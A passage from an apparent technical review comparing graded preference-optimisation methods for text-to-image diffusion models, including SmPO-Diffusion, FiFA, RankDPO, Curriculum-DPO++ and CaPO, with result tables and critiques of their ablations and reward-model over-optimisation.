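| 0.05 | 0.512 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.50 |
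| 0.2 | 0.550 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 2.45 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 4.62 |

The multiplier $k$ is almost proportional to the gap. A pair with a gap of about a fifth of the whole range counts as much as it would in Diffusion-DPO, where $k$ is 1 for every pair, and pairs with smaller gaps count less.

The probabilities can't be taken literally, because the formula gives the worst image in the dataset a 27% chance of beating the best one. The range also depends on only two of about a million images, so a single image with an extremely low score would shrink every multiplier. A larger $\gamma$ can offset that, so only the relative sizes of the multipliers are meaningful.

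### What smoothing adds to inversion

SmPO-Diffusion also changes how it adds noise to the two images, a change unrelated to how much better one image is than the other. Diffusion-DPO adds random noise, and Kim and colleagues objected that a generator never passes through the resulting images while generating. Lu and colleagues instead run the sampler backwards. Starting from the clean image, they repeatedly use the network to predict the noise and add a little of it, in at most nine steps, until the image is as noisy as the chosen time step requires. This is called DDIM inversion, after a common deterministic sampler. A final correction, ReNoise, repeats the last step using the network's prediction for the noisier image. The loss then compares how well the tuned and frozen networks predict the noise this procedure added.

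Lu and colleagues added the parts one at a time on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The scores are medians on the HPS v2 prompts, and PickScore, HPS v2.1 (an updated HPS v2) and CLIP are multiplied by 100.

| Training | PickScore | HPS v2.1 | ImageReward | Aesthetic | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.29 | 25.11 | 0.195 | 5.530 | 35.58 |
| with DDIM inversion | 21.72 | 28.71 | 0.761 | 5.748 | 36.41 |
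| with ReNoise as well | 21.87 | 29.01 | 0.778 | 5.786 | 36.73 |
| with smoothing as well | 22.08 | 29.31 | 0.885 | 5.831 | 37.19 |

Smoothing, the graded part of the method, accounts for 0.21 of the 0.79 gain in PickScore over Diffusion-DPO, or 27%. Its share of the gain is 7% on HPS v2.1, 16% on ImageReward, 15% on the aesthetic score and 29% on CLIP. Inversion and ReNoise account for the rest. There is no run with smoothing alone, so its effect without inversion is unknown.

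Even the last row doesn't isolate the effect of grading, because the table has no row in which PickScore chooses the winners and every pair has the same multiplier. PickScore agreed with users on 70.5% of test pairs in Ma and colleagues' comparison. If it does about as well on the training pairs, letting it choose the winners reverses roughly three labels in ten. If the first three rows used the users' labels, the step from 21.87 to 22.08 combines new labels with graded multipliers. If they already used PickScore's labels, the step credited to inversion includes the effect of relabelling. Lu and colleagues describe PickScore's labels as equivalent to cleaned data, and cleaner labels could improve a binary method too.

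Smoothing also has a smaller effect than a minor setting, the guidance scale used for the network's noise predictions during inversion. Lu and colleagues set this scale to 1. With smoothing, raising it to 5 lowers PickScore from 22.08 to 21.83, slightly below the 21.87 reached without smoothing.

On SDXL, the complete SmPO-Diffusion method raises HPS v2.1 to 32.53, compared with 30.06 for Diffusion-DPO and 28.45 for the untuned model, although CLIP barely changes (38.88 against 38.86). Training takes about 151 GPU hours instead of 976. Six people compared images for 50 prompts from four versions of SDXL, and overall they chose SmPO-Diffusion 72% of the time and Diffusion-DPO 22% of the time. None of these comparisons separates the effect of the grading from that of the inversion.

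### Changing the sensitivity and the reward model

The sensitivity factor controls how large the multipliers are. At $\gamma=2$ the largest possible multiplier is 0.92, and at $\gamma=20$ it is 9.2.

| Setting | PickScore | HPS v2.1 | ImageReward | Aesthetic | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no smoothing | 21.87 | 29.01 | 0.778 | 5.786 | 36.73 |
| $\gamma=2$ | 21.71 | 28.50 | 0.775 | 5.712 | 36.41 |
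| $\gamma=5$ | 21.94 | 28.57 | 0.772 | 5.812 | 36.79 |
| $\gamma=10$ | 22.08 | 29.31 | 0.885 | 5.831 | 37.19 |
| $\gamma=20$ | 21.96 | 29.27 | 0.854 | 5.798 | 36.93 |

Lu and colleagues suggest that the decline at $\gamma=20$ may come from over-optimising the reward model. The scores don't fit this well, because PickScore, which supplied the training signal, falls along with the other scores, and the off-target HPS v2.1 hardly moves. A simpler explanation is that the multipliers had become too large for the other training settings.

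At $\gamma=2$ the graded method does worse than no smoothing on all five scores, so its advantage depends on choosing the overall scale well. A fair control would be to try several uniform multipliers on the ungraded version. Li and colleagues did this with uniform margins, which recovered most of the gain in their case.

Replacing PickScore with other reward models gives a better view of over-optimisation. Each row below names the score that chose the winners and set the multipliers:

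| Source of the gaps | PickScore | HPS v2.1 | ImageReward | Aesthetic | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.08 | 29.31 | 0.885 | 5.831 | 37.19 |
| HPS v2.1 | 21.87 | 29.50 | 0.889 | 5.790 | 36.81 |
| ImageReward | 21.77 | 28.98 | 0.864 | 5.766 | 36.71 |
| LAION aesthetic | 22.01 | 29.26 | 0.832 | 5.958 | 36.16 |
| CLIP | 21.78 | 28.77 | 0.843 | 5.759 | 37.08 |

Training on the aesthetic score gives the highest aesthetic score, 5.958, and the lowest CLIP score, 36.16, which is also lower than the 36.73 without smoothing. The aesthetic score ignores the prompt, so the generator learned to make more attractive pictures that fit their prompts less well. PickScore and HPS v2.1 stay high, so this is a mild trade-off rather than a collapse.

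Scoring the pairs with ImageReward or CLIP doesn't produce the best results even on that model's own scores. A generator that was exploiting its reward model would be expected to score best on that model. As with ArenaPO, the fixed set of images limits how much the generator can exploit the reward model.

ImageReward also rises whichever source supplies the gaps, from 0.778 without smoothing to at least 0.832. CLIP was never trained on preferences, yet its gaps produce 60% of the ImageReward gain that PickScore's gaps produce. Part of the improvement may therefore come from using unequal or larger multipliers, regardless of what they measure. However, PickScore falls slightly when CLIP supplies the gaps.

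### Keeping only 5,000 pairs

Pick-a-Pic v2 contains mostly pairs with small PickScore gaps. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, treat these as noisy and remove nearly all of them. Their method, FiFA, gives each pair the score

$$f=\big|r(c,x^w)-r(c,x^l)\big|+0.5\,q(c)+0.5\log\lVert e(c)-e_k(c)\rVert$$

The first term is the reward gap. The second is a rating $q$ from 0 to 10 that the language model GPT-3.5 gives the prompt, with zero for violent or sexual content. In the third, $e(c)$ is a vector that represents the prompt and $e_k(c)$ is the vector of its $k$-th nearest neighbour, so unusual prompts score higher. FiFA keeps the 5,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 0.6% of the dataset, with at most five per prompt unless that leaves too few. Training then uses ordinary Diffusion-DPO with the users' labels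 and weights these pairs equally. Pham and colleagues started from the same 5,000 pairs in their experiment with synthetic labels.

Because the first term is an absolute value, a pair also ranks high when PickScore gives the image the user rejected a much higher score. FiFA keeps such a pair and trains on the user's choice. If PickScore's ranking is correct, the filter has selected a mislabelled pair with a large gap. The signed difference would have excluded these pairs.

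Selecting the pairs with the largest gaps, as the first term does, lowers the average prompt rating from 6.81 in the full dataset to 5.71 and, by most measures, makes the prompts less varied. The other two terms partly correct this. Adding the second term to the gap, without the third, raises the average rating to 7.84.

Yang and colleagues tuned two generators on Pick-a-Pic v2, filtered with PickScore, and on HPD v2, filtered with HPS v2. These are the scores on the HPS v2 prompts, multiplied by 100:

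| Training data | Pairs | SD 1.5 PickScore | SD 1.5 HPS v2 | SDXL PickScore | SDXL HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 20.79 | 26.76 | 22.71 to 22.76 | 27.63 |
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | all 850,000 | 21.23 | 27.09 | 23.10 | 28.09 |
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | 5,000 from FiFA | 21.84 | 27.84 | 23.17 | 28.18 |
| HPD v2 | all 645,000 | 21.05 | 27.19 | 22.80 | 27.81 |
| HPD v2 | 5,000 from FiFA | 20.98 | 27.91 | 22.75 | 28.19 |

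On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Pick-a-Pic data, FiFA has a clear lead. On SDXL its lead in PickScore is 0.07, hardly more than the 0.05 difference between two published figures for the same untuned model. With HPD v2 data, the filter used HPS v2, and the HPS v2 score rose well above the result for the full dataset. PickScore, which the filter did not use, ended below the full-dataset result on both generators, and on SDXL it was no higher than before tuning. Selecting pairs by a score can therefore favour that score over others even when the loss contains no grades.

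The difference was larger in human ratings than in the scores. Across 400 prompts with three annotators each, people preferred images from SDXL tuned on 5,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs 54.8% of the time and images from SDXL tuned on the full dataset 37.0% of the time. That lead is too large to be due to chance, but it comes from all the changes combined, including better prompts and different training settings. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, the filtered run used a learning rate ten times that of the full run and lowered it in stages. If both runs lasted 1,000 steps, the filtered run's learning rates summed to about four times the full run's.

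Yang and colleagues' component tests measure the effect of the score gap more directly, because they compare subsets of Pick-a-Pic v2 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training on pairs with large gaps worked much better than training on a random subset, and training on pairs with small gaps worked worst. Selecting for prompt quality or variety alone made little difference, but adding both criteria to large gaps improved the results somewhat. Performance peaked at 5,000 pairs. Smaller subsets led to overfitting on a few prompts, while larger ones included pairs with smaller gaps or poorer prompts.

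This is good evidence that the estimated gap helps to choose useful training pairs, even without a new loss function. Its one serious limitation is that these tests measured success by PickScore, the same score used to choose the pairs.

The filter's clearest safety benefit comes from how it selects prompts. Yang and colleagues generated 200 images for each of three neutral prompts about women and judged by hand whether each image was harmful, for example because it contained nudity. Training on all of Pick-a-Pic v2 raised the rate of harmful images by at least 30% for every prompt, while the model trained on the filtered data produced fewer harmful images than the untuned one. Filtering by reward gap alone would not have achieved this, because large gaps were more common among the worse prompts.

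### How informative is a large gap?

Yang and colleagues support their preference for large reward gaps with a theorem about experimental design. Suppose an image's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and the task is to learn the weights from noisy measurements of the difference in reward between paired images. Pairs with larger differences in features provide more information about the weights, and a large reward gap usually means a large difference in features.

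The theorem assumes that every measurement has numerical noise of the same kind. A win/loss label is different, because its outcome becomes predictable when the gap is large, and a predictable outcome teaches little. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one label gives about the scale of the scores is proportional to

$$d^2\,\sigma(d)\,\sigma(-d)$$

where $d$ is the true gap. This is zero for a tie and approaches zero again for very large gaps. It is highest at $d\approx2.4$, where people choose the better image about 92% of the time. If the aim were to learn the reward, the best pairs would be fairly clear wins and not the most extreme ones.

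Selecting the pairs with the largest estimated gaps also tends to select large overestimates, because each estimate is the true gap plus an error. If true gaps and errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, the true gap in a selected pair is on average half its estimate. The selected pairs are still clearer than typical pairs.

### Ranking four images instead of comparing two

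*Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Karthik, Coskun and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method, *RankDPO*, and a new dataset, Syn-Pic, built without human raters. SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, PixArt-Σ and Stable Cascade each generated one image for each of 58,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic v2. Five reward models then compared the four images for each prompt: HPS v2.1, PickScore, ImageReward, VQAscore and MPS, another model of human preference. The dataset cost about \$200, compared with an estimated \$48,000 to have people label the pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2.

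An image's grade $\phi$ is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With five reward models and three opponents, each image takes part in 15 comparisons, so an image that wins 12 of them has a grade of 0.8. When a reward model such as PickScore scores one image above another, that counts as one win, whatever the margin. This avoids having to convert the five models' scores to a common scale, but it can exaggerate small gaps, because an image that narrowly wins under all five models gets the same credit as one that wins by large margins.

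The grades determine the ranks $\tau$, with 1 for the best image, and RankDPO applies the Diffusion-DPO loss to all six pairs. The weight of a pair borrows a formula from search engines, where errors near the top of a list matter most:

$$\Delta_{ij}=\big|2^{\phi_i}-2^{\phi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

The first factor depends on the difference in grade, and the second on the two ranks. If all five reward models agree on the order, the grades are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the pairs share the total weight as follows:

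| Pair of ranks | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| first and fourth | 45% |
| first and third | 29% |
| first and second | 12% |
| second and fourth | 9% |
| second and third | 3% |
| third and fourth | 1% |

The three pairs that include the best image receive 86% of the weight. The pair ranked first and second gets about eight times the weight of the pair ranked third and fourth, although the images in each pair differ in grade by one third. RankDPO's weights therefore depend on both the size of the grade gap and its position in the ranking. A pair of images with the same grade gets no weight.

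These weights multiply the whole loss, so doubling a pair's weight doubles its push at the same difference in implicit reward. SmPO-Diffusion's multiplier instead acts inside the sigmoid, where a large value makes the push fade sooner. With weights outside the sigmoid, a near tie's difference in implicit reward can't overtake a clear win's if both start from the same point and the near tie has the smaller weight, however long training lasts. The weights also don't create a point at which the push stops.

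### RankDPO without the weights

The RankDPO experiments, unlike most work in this area, include a comparison with plain Diffusion-DPO trained on the same images with labels from the same reward models. Karthik and colleagues tuned SDXL and tested it on DPG-Bench, whose prompts average 67 words. The DSG score is the percentage of questions about the prompt that a vision-language model answers correctly from the image. Q-Align rates visual quality automatically from 0 to 1.

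| Training of SDXL | DSG | VQAscore | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 74.65 | 84.33 | 0.72 |
| Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic v2 | 76.74 | 85.67 | 0.74 |
| Diffusion-DPO on Syn-Pic, random labels | 75.66 | 84.42 | 0.74 |
| Diffusion-DPO on Syn-Pic, labels from HPS v2.1 | 78.04 | 86.22 | 0.83 |
| Diffusion-DPO on Syn-Pic, labels from five reward models | 78.84 | 86.27 | 0.81 |
| the same, weighted by the difference in grade | 79.15 | 87.43 | 0.82 |
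| RankDPO | 79.26 | 87.52 | 0.81 |
| RankDPO on images from SDXL alone | 78.40 | 86.76 | 0.74 |

Binary labels on the new images give 91% of RankDPO's gain in DSG and all of its gain in Q-Align. The weights supply 39% of the gain in VQAscore, and nearly all of that share comes from the difference in grade. But VQAscore was one of the five reward models that labelled the data, so it isn't an off-target metric. On DSG, which wasn't used for labelling, the weights add 0.42 points.

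The 0.42-point difference may be accidental. Karthik and colleagues give no error bars, and DSG rose by 1.01 points even when the winner of each pair was chosen at random. Random labels contain no preference to learn, and the updates they produce for a pair cancel on average at the start of training.

The choice of images mattered more. With the same weights, using four SDXL images per prompt instead of one from each generator lowered Q-Align from 0.81 to 0.74, while DSG fell by less than a point. SDXL evidently learned some of its visual quality from the other generators. Simple fine-tuning on only the winning images reached a Q-Align score of 0.78. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium gained less from Syn-Pic, which raised its DSG score from 85.54 to 86.78 and its Q-Align score from 0.67 to 0.68.

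Karthik and colleagues also expect using several reward models to reduce over-optimisation, because a flawed image would win only if most of the models scored it too highly. The comparison with HPS v2.1 is loosely consistent with this. HPS v2.1 alone gave the highest visual quality, 0.83, while the five models together gave slightly lower quality but better agreement with the prompt. These results come from single runs of 400 steps, so they don't show whether using five models reduces over-optimisation in longer training.

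### Starting with the clearest wins

Curriculum learning presents easy examples before hard ones. Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum-DPO++*, apply it to preference pairs and treat a large reward gap as easy. The data part of their method comes from an earlier version, Curriculum-DPO, and works in four steps:

1. A reward model scores many images for each prompt. For two of the three datasets, the researchers generated 500 images per prompt.
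2. The program pairs the images, takes the higher-scoring one as the winner, and drops pairs whose gap is below a cutoff.
3. It divides the remaining pairs into five groups, from the largest gaps to the smallest.
4. Training begins with the first group and adds the next one after every 400 iterations. From iteration 1,600, it draws from all five groups until it ends at iteration 10,000.

The ordered phase therefore takes up only 16% of the run. Easy pairs stay in the pool when harder ones are added, so the generator trains on them more often than it would under random sampling. A benefit from the curriculum could come from this extra weight rather than from the order. Testing that would require a run with the same total number of draws from each group, but in random order.

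Curriculum-DPO++ adds a curriculum for the generator itself. It tunes only small added matrices, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and the rank of these matrices limits how much the generator can change. Training starts with a low rank and few trainable layers, and both increase as harder pairs are introduced. This is meant to stop a flexible model from overfitting on the easy pairs.

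They tested the methods on Stable Diffusion and on a latent consistency model (LCM), a faster generator distilled from it that needs only eight steps per image. The reward was either HPS v2, the LAION aesthetic score, or text alignment, which measures how closely an automatic caption of the image matches the prompt. One set of prompts described animals, and another was DrawBench, a standard list of 200 prompts. The table shows a selection of averages over three runs:

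| Generator and prompts | Reward | Untuned | DPO | Curriculum-DPO | Curriculum-DPO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCM, animals | HPS v2 | 0.2912 | 0.2990 | 0.3237 | 0.3241 |
| LCM, DrawBench | HPS v2 | 0.2610 | 0.2814 | 0.2851 | 0.2903 |
| LCM, animals | aesthetic | 6.05 | 6.47 | 6.64 | 6.71 |
| Stable Diffusion, animals | HPS v2 | 0.2784 | 0.2827 | 0.2856 | 0.3325 |
| Stable Diffusion, DrawBench | HPS v2 | 0.2646 | 0.2672 | 0.2681 | 0.2955 |
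| Stable Diffusion, DrawBench | text alignment | 0.600 | 0.608 | 0.623 | 0.625 |

DPO and Curriculum-DPO use the same reward model and number of iterations, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of the order of the pairs. Curriculum-DPO scores higher every time, but the margin varies widely. With HPS v2 as the reward and animal prompts, the curriculum adds 0.025 on the LCM and only 0.003 on Stable Diffusion. The growing matrices add almost nothing on the LCM but 0.047 on Stable Diffusion.

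The training settings may explain the second jump. On the LCM, Curriculum-DPO++ ends with a rank of 64, which the other methods use throughout. On Stable Diffusion, it ends with a rank of 16, while the others use 8. The largest gains from the second curriculum appear where the tuned model also has twice the rank of the others, so they might shrink in a comparison at equal rank.

Results on the third dataset, 150,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, are inconclusive for Stable Diffusion because the published figures for both curriculum methods are identical to the LCM's, including the error ranges. This is probably a copying mistake.

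Croitoru and colleagues say that the lower cutoff reduces the risk of learning the reward model's biases. The scores above can't show whether it does, because each generator was evaluated with the same reward model used to tune it. A generator that had learned to exploit HPS v2 would also score higher on HPS v2.

The same researchers propose a curriculum that needs no reward model. They generate the winner from the full prompt and the loser from a representation of the prompt with some of its numbers set to zero. They start by zeroing 90%, which usually makes the loser an obviously worse match for the prompt, and lower the share by ten percentage points every 1,000 steps. The zeroed share serves as an estimate of the gap between the two images, so the generator has no score to exploit. But this share only measures damage to the prompt, and the damaged prompt can sometimes produce the better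 image.

### Three treatments of a near tie

SmPO-Diffusion and RankDPO give near ties a small weight, FiFA drops almost all of them, and Curriculum-DPO++ drops the closest ones and leaves the rest until later in training. These choices reflect different interpretations of a small gap in scores. Yang and colleagues take it as a sign that the label could easily have gone the other way. Croitoru and colleagues treat pairs with a small gap above the cutoff as subtle examples that the generator can learn from after it has mastered the obvious ones.

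Both ideas can be right, because the labels come from different sources. FiFA keeps the users' choices, which are close to random when two images are about equally good. In Curriculum-DPO++, the reward model labels the pairs, so the order always agrees with the score and there are no accidental clicks. Pairs with a small score gap then contain a different kind of error. The reward model may score one of two equally good images higher because of a slight bias, such as one towards stronger colours. This bias acts in the same direction across thousands of pairs, so it doesn't average out as accidental clicks can.

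Down-weighting near ties is more cautious than filtering them out when the score gaps are uncertain. A small error in the estimated gap changes a pair's weight only slightly, whereas a fixed cutoff may keep one pair and drop another that is almost identical. But when most of the dataset consists of near ties, as in Pick-a-Pic v2, many small weights can still add up to a large influence.

Yang and colleagues ran a test that bears on this. They replaced the binary loss with a soft label calculated from PickScore, which gives near ties little push at the start of training:

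$$p=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r^w-r^l}{0.01}\right)$$

With soft labels, choosing pairs with FiFA still raised PickScore faster than the alternatives, including selection by gap alone. Down-weighting near ties evidently didn't give the full benefit of removing them. The result is again limited to PickScore, which was used to compute the soft labels, select the pairs and evaluate the outcome.

These conversions are also arbitrary. On PickScore's usual scale, where most images score between 0.20 and 0.24, the formula converts a gap of 0.01 into a win probability of 73%. In SmPO-Diffusion, 73% is the probability for the largest gap that the dataset allows. The two methods therefore assign very different probabilities to gaps from the same reward model, and neither tests them against how often people prefer the higher-scoring image.

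All four methods keep a loss without a stopping point, so however they treat near ties, training still pushes the model to widen the preference margin on the remaining pairs. FiFA may even increase this pressure by repeating a small set of pairs more often. Its run on Stable Diffusion 1.5 processes 128 pairs in each of 1,000 steps, or about 26 passes through the same 5,000 pairs, while the usual Diffusion-DPO run makes nearly five passes through the whole dataset.

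## Gaps measured as calibrated win rates

Doubling or cubing all of a reward model's scores changes the gaps between them but not their order, so the model predicts human choices just as accurately. Suppose a model scores two images 0.1 apart, and people prefer the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. The model ranks the images correctly, but the Bradley-Terry formula converts a gap of 0.1 into a win probability of only 52%, so a method that relied on the gap would treat a fairly clear preference as a near tie.

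Bradley-Terry training should prevent this, but only for pairs like those in the training data, and only if the network hasn't memorised individual labels. Other scores aren't on a Bradley-Terry scale. VILA is a rating of attractiveness from 1 to 10, and VQAscore is a probability.

Adding scores from different models makes the problem worse. In Lee and colleagues' tests, images from the untuned SDXL average 11.30 on MPS (a model of overall human preference), 5.95 on VILA (a model of attractiveness) and 0.826 on VQAscore. In a plain sum, a half-point rise in VILA would count as much as a rise in VQAscore from 0.4 to 0.9. Weights could correct this, but choosing them requires knowing what a point on each scale is worth.

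### From scores to win rates

CaPO, which Lee and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind and the South Korean university KAIST, replaces each score with an estimated win rate. The untuned generator makes $N=16$ images for a prompt, and a reward model scores them. Each image's calibrated reward is its average predicted chance of beating the other 15:

$$W_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

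For a chosen winner and loser, training then fits the scaled difference in implicit reward, $v$, to the target $g=W^w-W^l$. The prompts came from DiffusionDB, a collection of text-to-image prompts. Lee and colleagues also tried 8 and 32 images per prompt, but chose 16 to balance compute and performance.

Azar and colleagues, who introduced IPO, call the idea behind $W$ the general preference. It measures how often an image would beat a typical image from the reference model, so it is easier to interpret than a raw score and always lies between 0 and 1. These limits also matter for over-optimisation, because probabilities in the exact solution $p^*$ grow exponentially with reward and a single huge score could dominate. With a reward between 0 and 1, tuning can't change the relative probability of two images by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. An image that exploits an error in the reward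 model still gets the highest reward, though, so the limits reduce the benefit of exploiting errors but don't remove it.

### What the averaging corrects

Take four images whose scores are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and then multiply every score by 20.

| Original score | Win rate | Score times 20 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 2 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 4 | 0.66 |
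| 0.3 | 0.55 | 6 | 0.95 |

The gap between the best and worst images is 0.10 in one case and 0.91 in the other, although the images and their order are the same and a reward model would have the same accuracy on either scale. At most one of these gaps can match how often people prefer the best image to the worst, and the formula does not show which one.

When the scores lie close together, the averaging hardly does anything. For small differences, $\sigma(d)\approx\frac12+\frac d4$, and therefore

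$$W_i-W_j\approx\frac{N}{4(N-1)}\,(r_i-r_j)$$

With 16 images, the target is about 0.27 times the raw gap. When the scores instead lie very far apart, every comparison is a near-certain win or loss. The best image has a win rate of 1 and the worst has 0, so the target is 1 for every best-and-worst pair, which makes CaPO identical to IPO. CaPO therefore lies between regression on raw scores and IPO, which has no grading, and its position depends on the scale of the reward model's scores.

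With a single reward, some errors in scale are harmless, because multiplying every target by the same constant is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by that constant and changing the size of the updates. Lee and colleagues chose $\beta$ by trial, which could compensate for scores that were uniformly too small but could not restore distinctions lost when large scores push most win rates towards 0 or 1.

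The averaging also leaves the order of the images unchanged, including which are best and worst, because $W_i$ always rises with $r_i$. Averaging over 15 rivals reduces the effect of errors in the rivals' scores, but an error in the image's own score enters all 15 comparisons. If a reward model overrates an image because of its strong colours, the image's win rate is also too high.

The supplement shows how loosely the method treats the scale. For VQAscore, which wasn't trained on pairs, Lee and colleagues set the win probability of an image with score $s$ over one with score $s'$ to

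$$P=\frac{s^{\alpha}}{s^{\alpha}+s'^{\,\alpha}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\alpha\log s$ as the reward. They used $\alpha=1$ because it worked well in their experiments. At that setting, an image scoring 0.9 has a 60% chance of beating one scoring 0.6, and doubling $\alpha$ would raise this to 69%. VILA's ratings went into the sigmoid unchanged, so a one-point advantage became a 73% chance of winning, although nothing about a ten-point rating scale implies that figure.

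To check calibration in the usual sense, researchers would group pairs by predicted win probability and compare the predictions with human votes. In the 70% group, for example, people should choose the favourite about 70% of the time. If they didn't, dividing all the scores by a constant fitted to the votes would often help. Lee and colleagues report no such test. Their histograms show that the calibrated rewards are centred and lie between 0 and 1. The formula guarantees both properties even for a reward model that scores images at random, so "normalised" would describe these win rates better than "calibrated".

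### Pairs from several rewards

With several rewards, no single score identifies the best and worst images, so the program compares the images' win rates on every reward. One image dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward. The candidate winners are the images that no other image dominates (the upper Pareto frontier), and the candidate losers are the images that dominate no other (the lower frontier). The program removes images that are on both frontiers, then draws a winner and a loser at random from the remaining candidates. The target for each pair is the difference between the two images' average win rates across the rewards.

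Grading can correct the direction of an update as well as its strength, because an image can reach the upper frontier by excelling on one reward while failing on another. Suppose the winner has win rates of 0.95 for attractiveness and 0.10 for fidelity to the prompt, while the loser has 0.45 and 0.70. The averages are 0.525 and 0.575, so the target is −0.05, and CaPO trains the model to favour the loser slightly. DPO and IPO do not use the size of the target, so they push the model towards the winner as they would for any other pair.

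Averaging win rates doesn't give the rewards equal influence. For 16 images whose VQAscores run from 0.60 to 0.95 and whose VILA ratings span one point, the target is about 0.12 from VQAscore alone and about 0.25 from VILA alone. Setting $\alpha=1$ therefore acts as a hidden weight on prompt fidelity, much like the hand-picked weights that CaPO was supposed to replace.

### Tests with one reward

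Lee and colleagues tuned SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3-M) with each of the three rewards. DPO, IPO and CaPO all used reward-model labels, so relabelling can't explain the differences between them, though it might for SmPO-Diffusion. For each score, the table gives the percentage of comparisons that the tuned model won against the untuned one. The comparisons used PartiPrompts for SDXL and the longer prompts from DPG-Bench for SD3-M.

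| Training reward | Loss | SDXL MPS | SDXL VQAscore | SDXL VILA | SD3-M MPS | SD3-M VQAscore | SD3-M VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | DPO | 58.5 | 49.3 | 61.7 | 55.2 | 53.2 | 54.4 |
| MPS | IPO | 56.8 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 51.1 | 52.1 | 48.3 |
| MPS | CaPO | 61.1 | 49.7 | 64.9 | 58.1 | 53.3 | 63.4 |
| VQAscore | DPO | 53.1 | 50.6 | 55.9 | 52.1 | 53.2 | 52.9 |
| VQAscore | IPO | 53.1 | 51.9 | 53.8 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 51.1 |
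| VQAscore | CaPO | 55.5 | 53.2 | 58.7 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 59.4 |
| VILA | DPO | 52.6 | 46.4 | 81.8 | 53.1 | 48.7 | 70.1 |
| VILA | IPO | 53.3 | 48.5 | 76.1 | 58.3 | 50.2 | 70.8 |
| VILA | CaPO | 54.1 | 49.6 | 83.1 | 57.4 | 50.8 | 74.0 |

The runs trained on VILA are again the clearest test of over-optimisation. On SDXL, CaPO gained slightly more on VILA than DPO, and its off-target win rate on VQAscore was 49.6%, higher than DPO's or IPO's. If each win rate has a sampling error of about 1.2 points, the difference between two win rates has an error of up to about 1.75 points. CaPO's 3.2-point lead over DPO is therefore suggestive. The comparison with IPO is the one relevant to grading, and CaPO's 1.1-point lead there could easily be due to chance.

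CaPO has the highest win rate in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and this consistency is more persuasive than any single result. Averaged over the off-target scores, it leads IPO by 1.6 points on SDXL and 4.3 on SD3-M, and it also gains more than IPO on the training reward every time. A weaker update would usually give up some of the gain on the training reward to protect the off-target scores, but CaPO did not make that trade-off.

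The large lead on SD3-M is partly due to a weak baseline. SD3-M trained with IPO on MPS reached a win rate of only 51.1% on MPS, so it had barely learned the reward. Lee and colleagues tried three values of $\beta$ for each loss, from 50 to 200 for IPO and from 30 to 100 for CaPO. A value below 50 might have let the IPO model move further from the reference model.

The two losses also differ in the average size of their targets. If CaPO's targets average 0.25, CaPO with $\beta=500$ aims for the same average difference in implicit reward as IPO with $\beta=2{,}000$. Giving every pair CaPO's average target, or shuffling its targets among the pairs, would show whether the individual gaps matter, but the paper includes neither control. It also has no run that regresses on raw scores, so its central claim, that converting scores to win rates reduces over-optimisation, is untested.

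Lee and colleagues' method of choosing the final model could also have hidden some off-target damage. They tested each run every 1,000 steps on a subset of PartiPrompts and kept the version with the highest win rate on the training reward. This method may favour a later version whose VILA score is still rising even though its fidelity to the prompt has begun to fall. The SDXL test also drew on PartiPrompts, so some of the same prompts may have been used both to choose the model and to evaluate it.

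### Tests with three rewards

Combining the three rewards removed the drop in prompt fidelity under every loss. Unless noted, all rows below use pairs from the Pareto frontiers. Lee and colleagues changed the noise-level weights for all three losses, which gives noisier steps more influence. The last row removes this change.

| Training on three rewards | SDXL MPS | SDXL VQAscore | SDXL VILA | SD3-M MPS | SD3-M VQAscore | SD3-M VILA |
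|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.1 | 52.9 | 78.6 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 68.7 |
| IPO | 57.8 | 52.0 | 74.4 | 55.5 | 54.6 | 64.7 |
| CaPO | 61.2 | 54.6 | 79.2 | 59.0 | 55.7 | 69.3 |
| CaPO, pairs chosen by the sum of win rates | 61.2 | 52.5 | 75.0 | 57.8 | 54.3 | 57.0 |
| CaPO, constant noise-level weights | 56.5 | 51.8 | 70.8 | 54.9 | 53.6 | 55.7 |

On SDXL, DPO's win rate on VQAscore rose from 46.4% when VILA was the only reward to 52.9% with all three rewards. That 6.5-point gain is about twice the gain from replacing DPO with CaPO in the VILA run. But VQAscore now helped choose the training pairs, so it was no longer an off-target metric.

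CaPO again beats DPO and IPO on every score, but changing the noise-level weights has a larger effect. On SDXL, CaPO with the original weights does worse than both DPO and IPO with the new weights. The paper reports searching for the best weights only with CaPO and then applies the result to all three losses, which may have favoured CaPO somewhat.

Frontier selection mainly improved attractiveness. On SD3-M, it raised the win rate on VILA by 12.3 points for CaPO and 13.7 points for DPO, compared with choosing pairs by the sum of win rates. Since DPO gained as much as CaPO, the benefit doesn't depend on a graded target. The sum also used calibrated rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether summing raw scores would have done worse.

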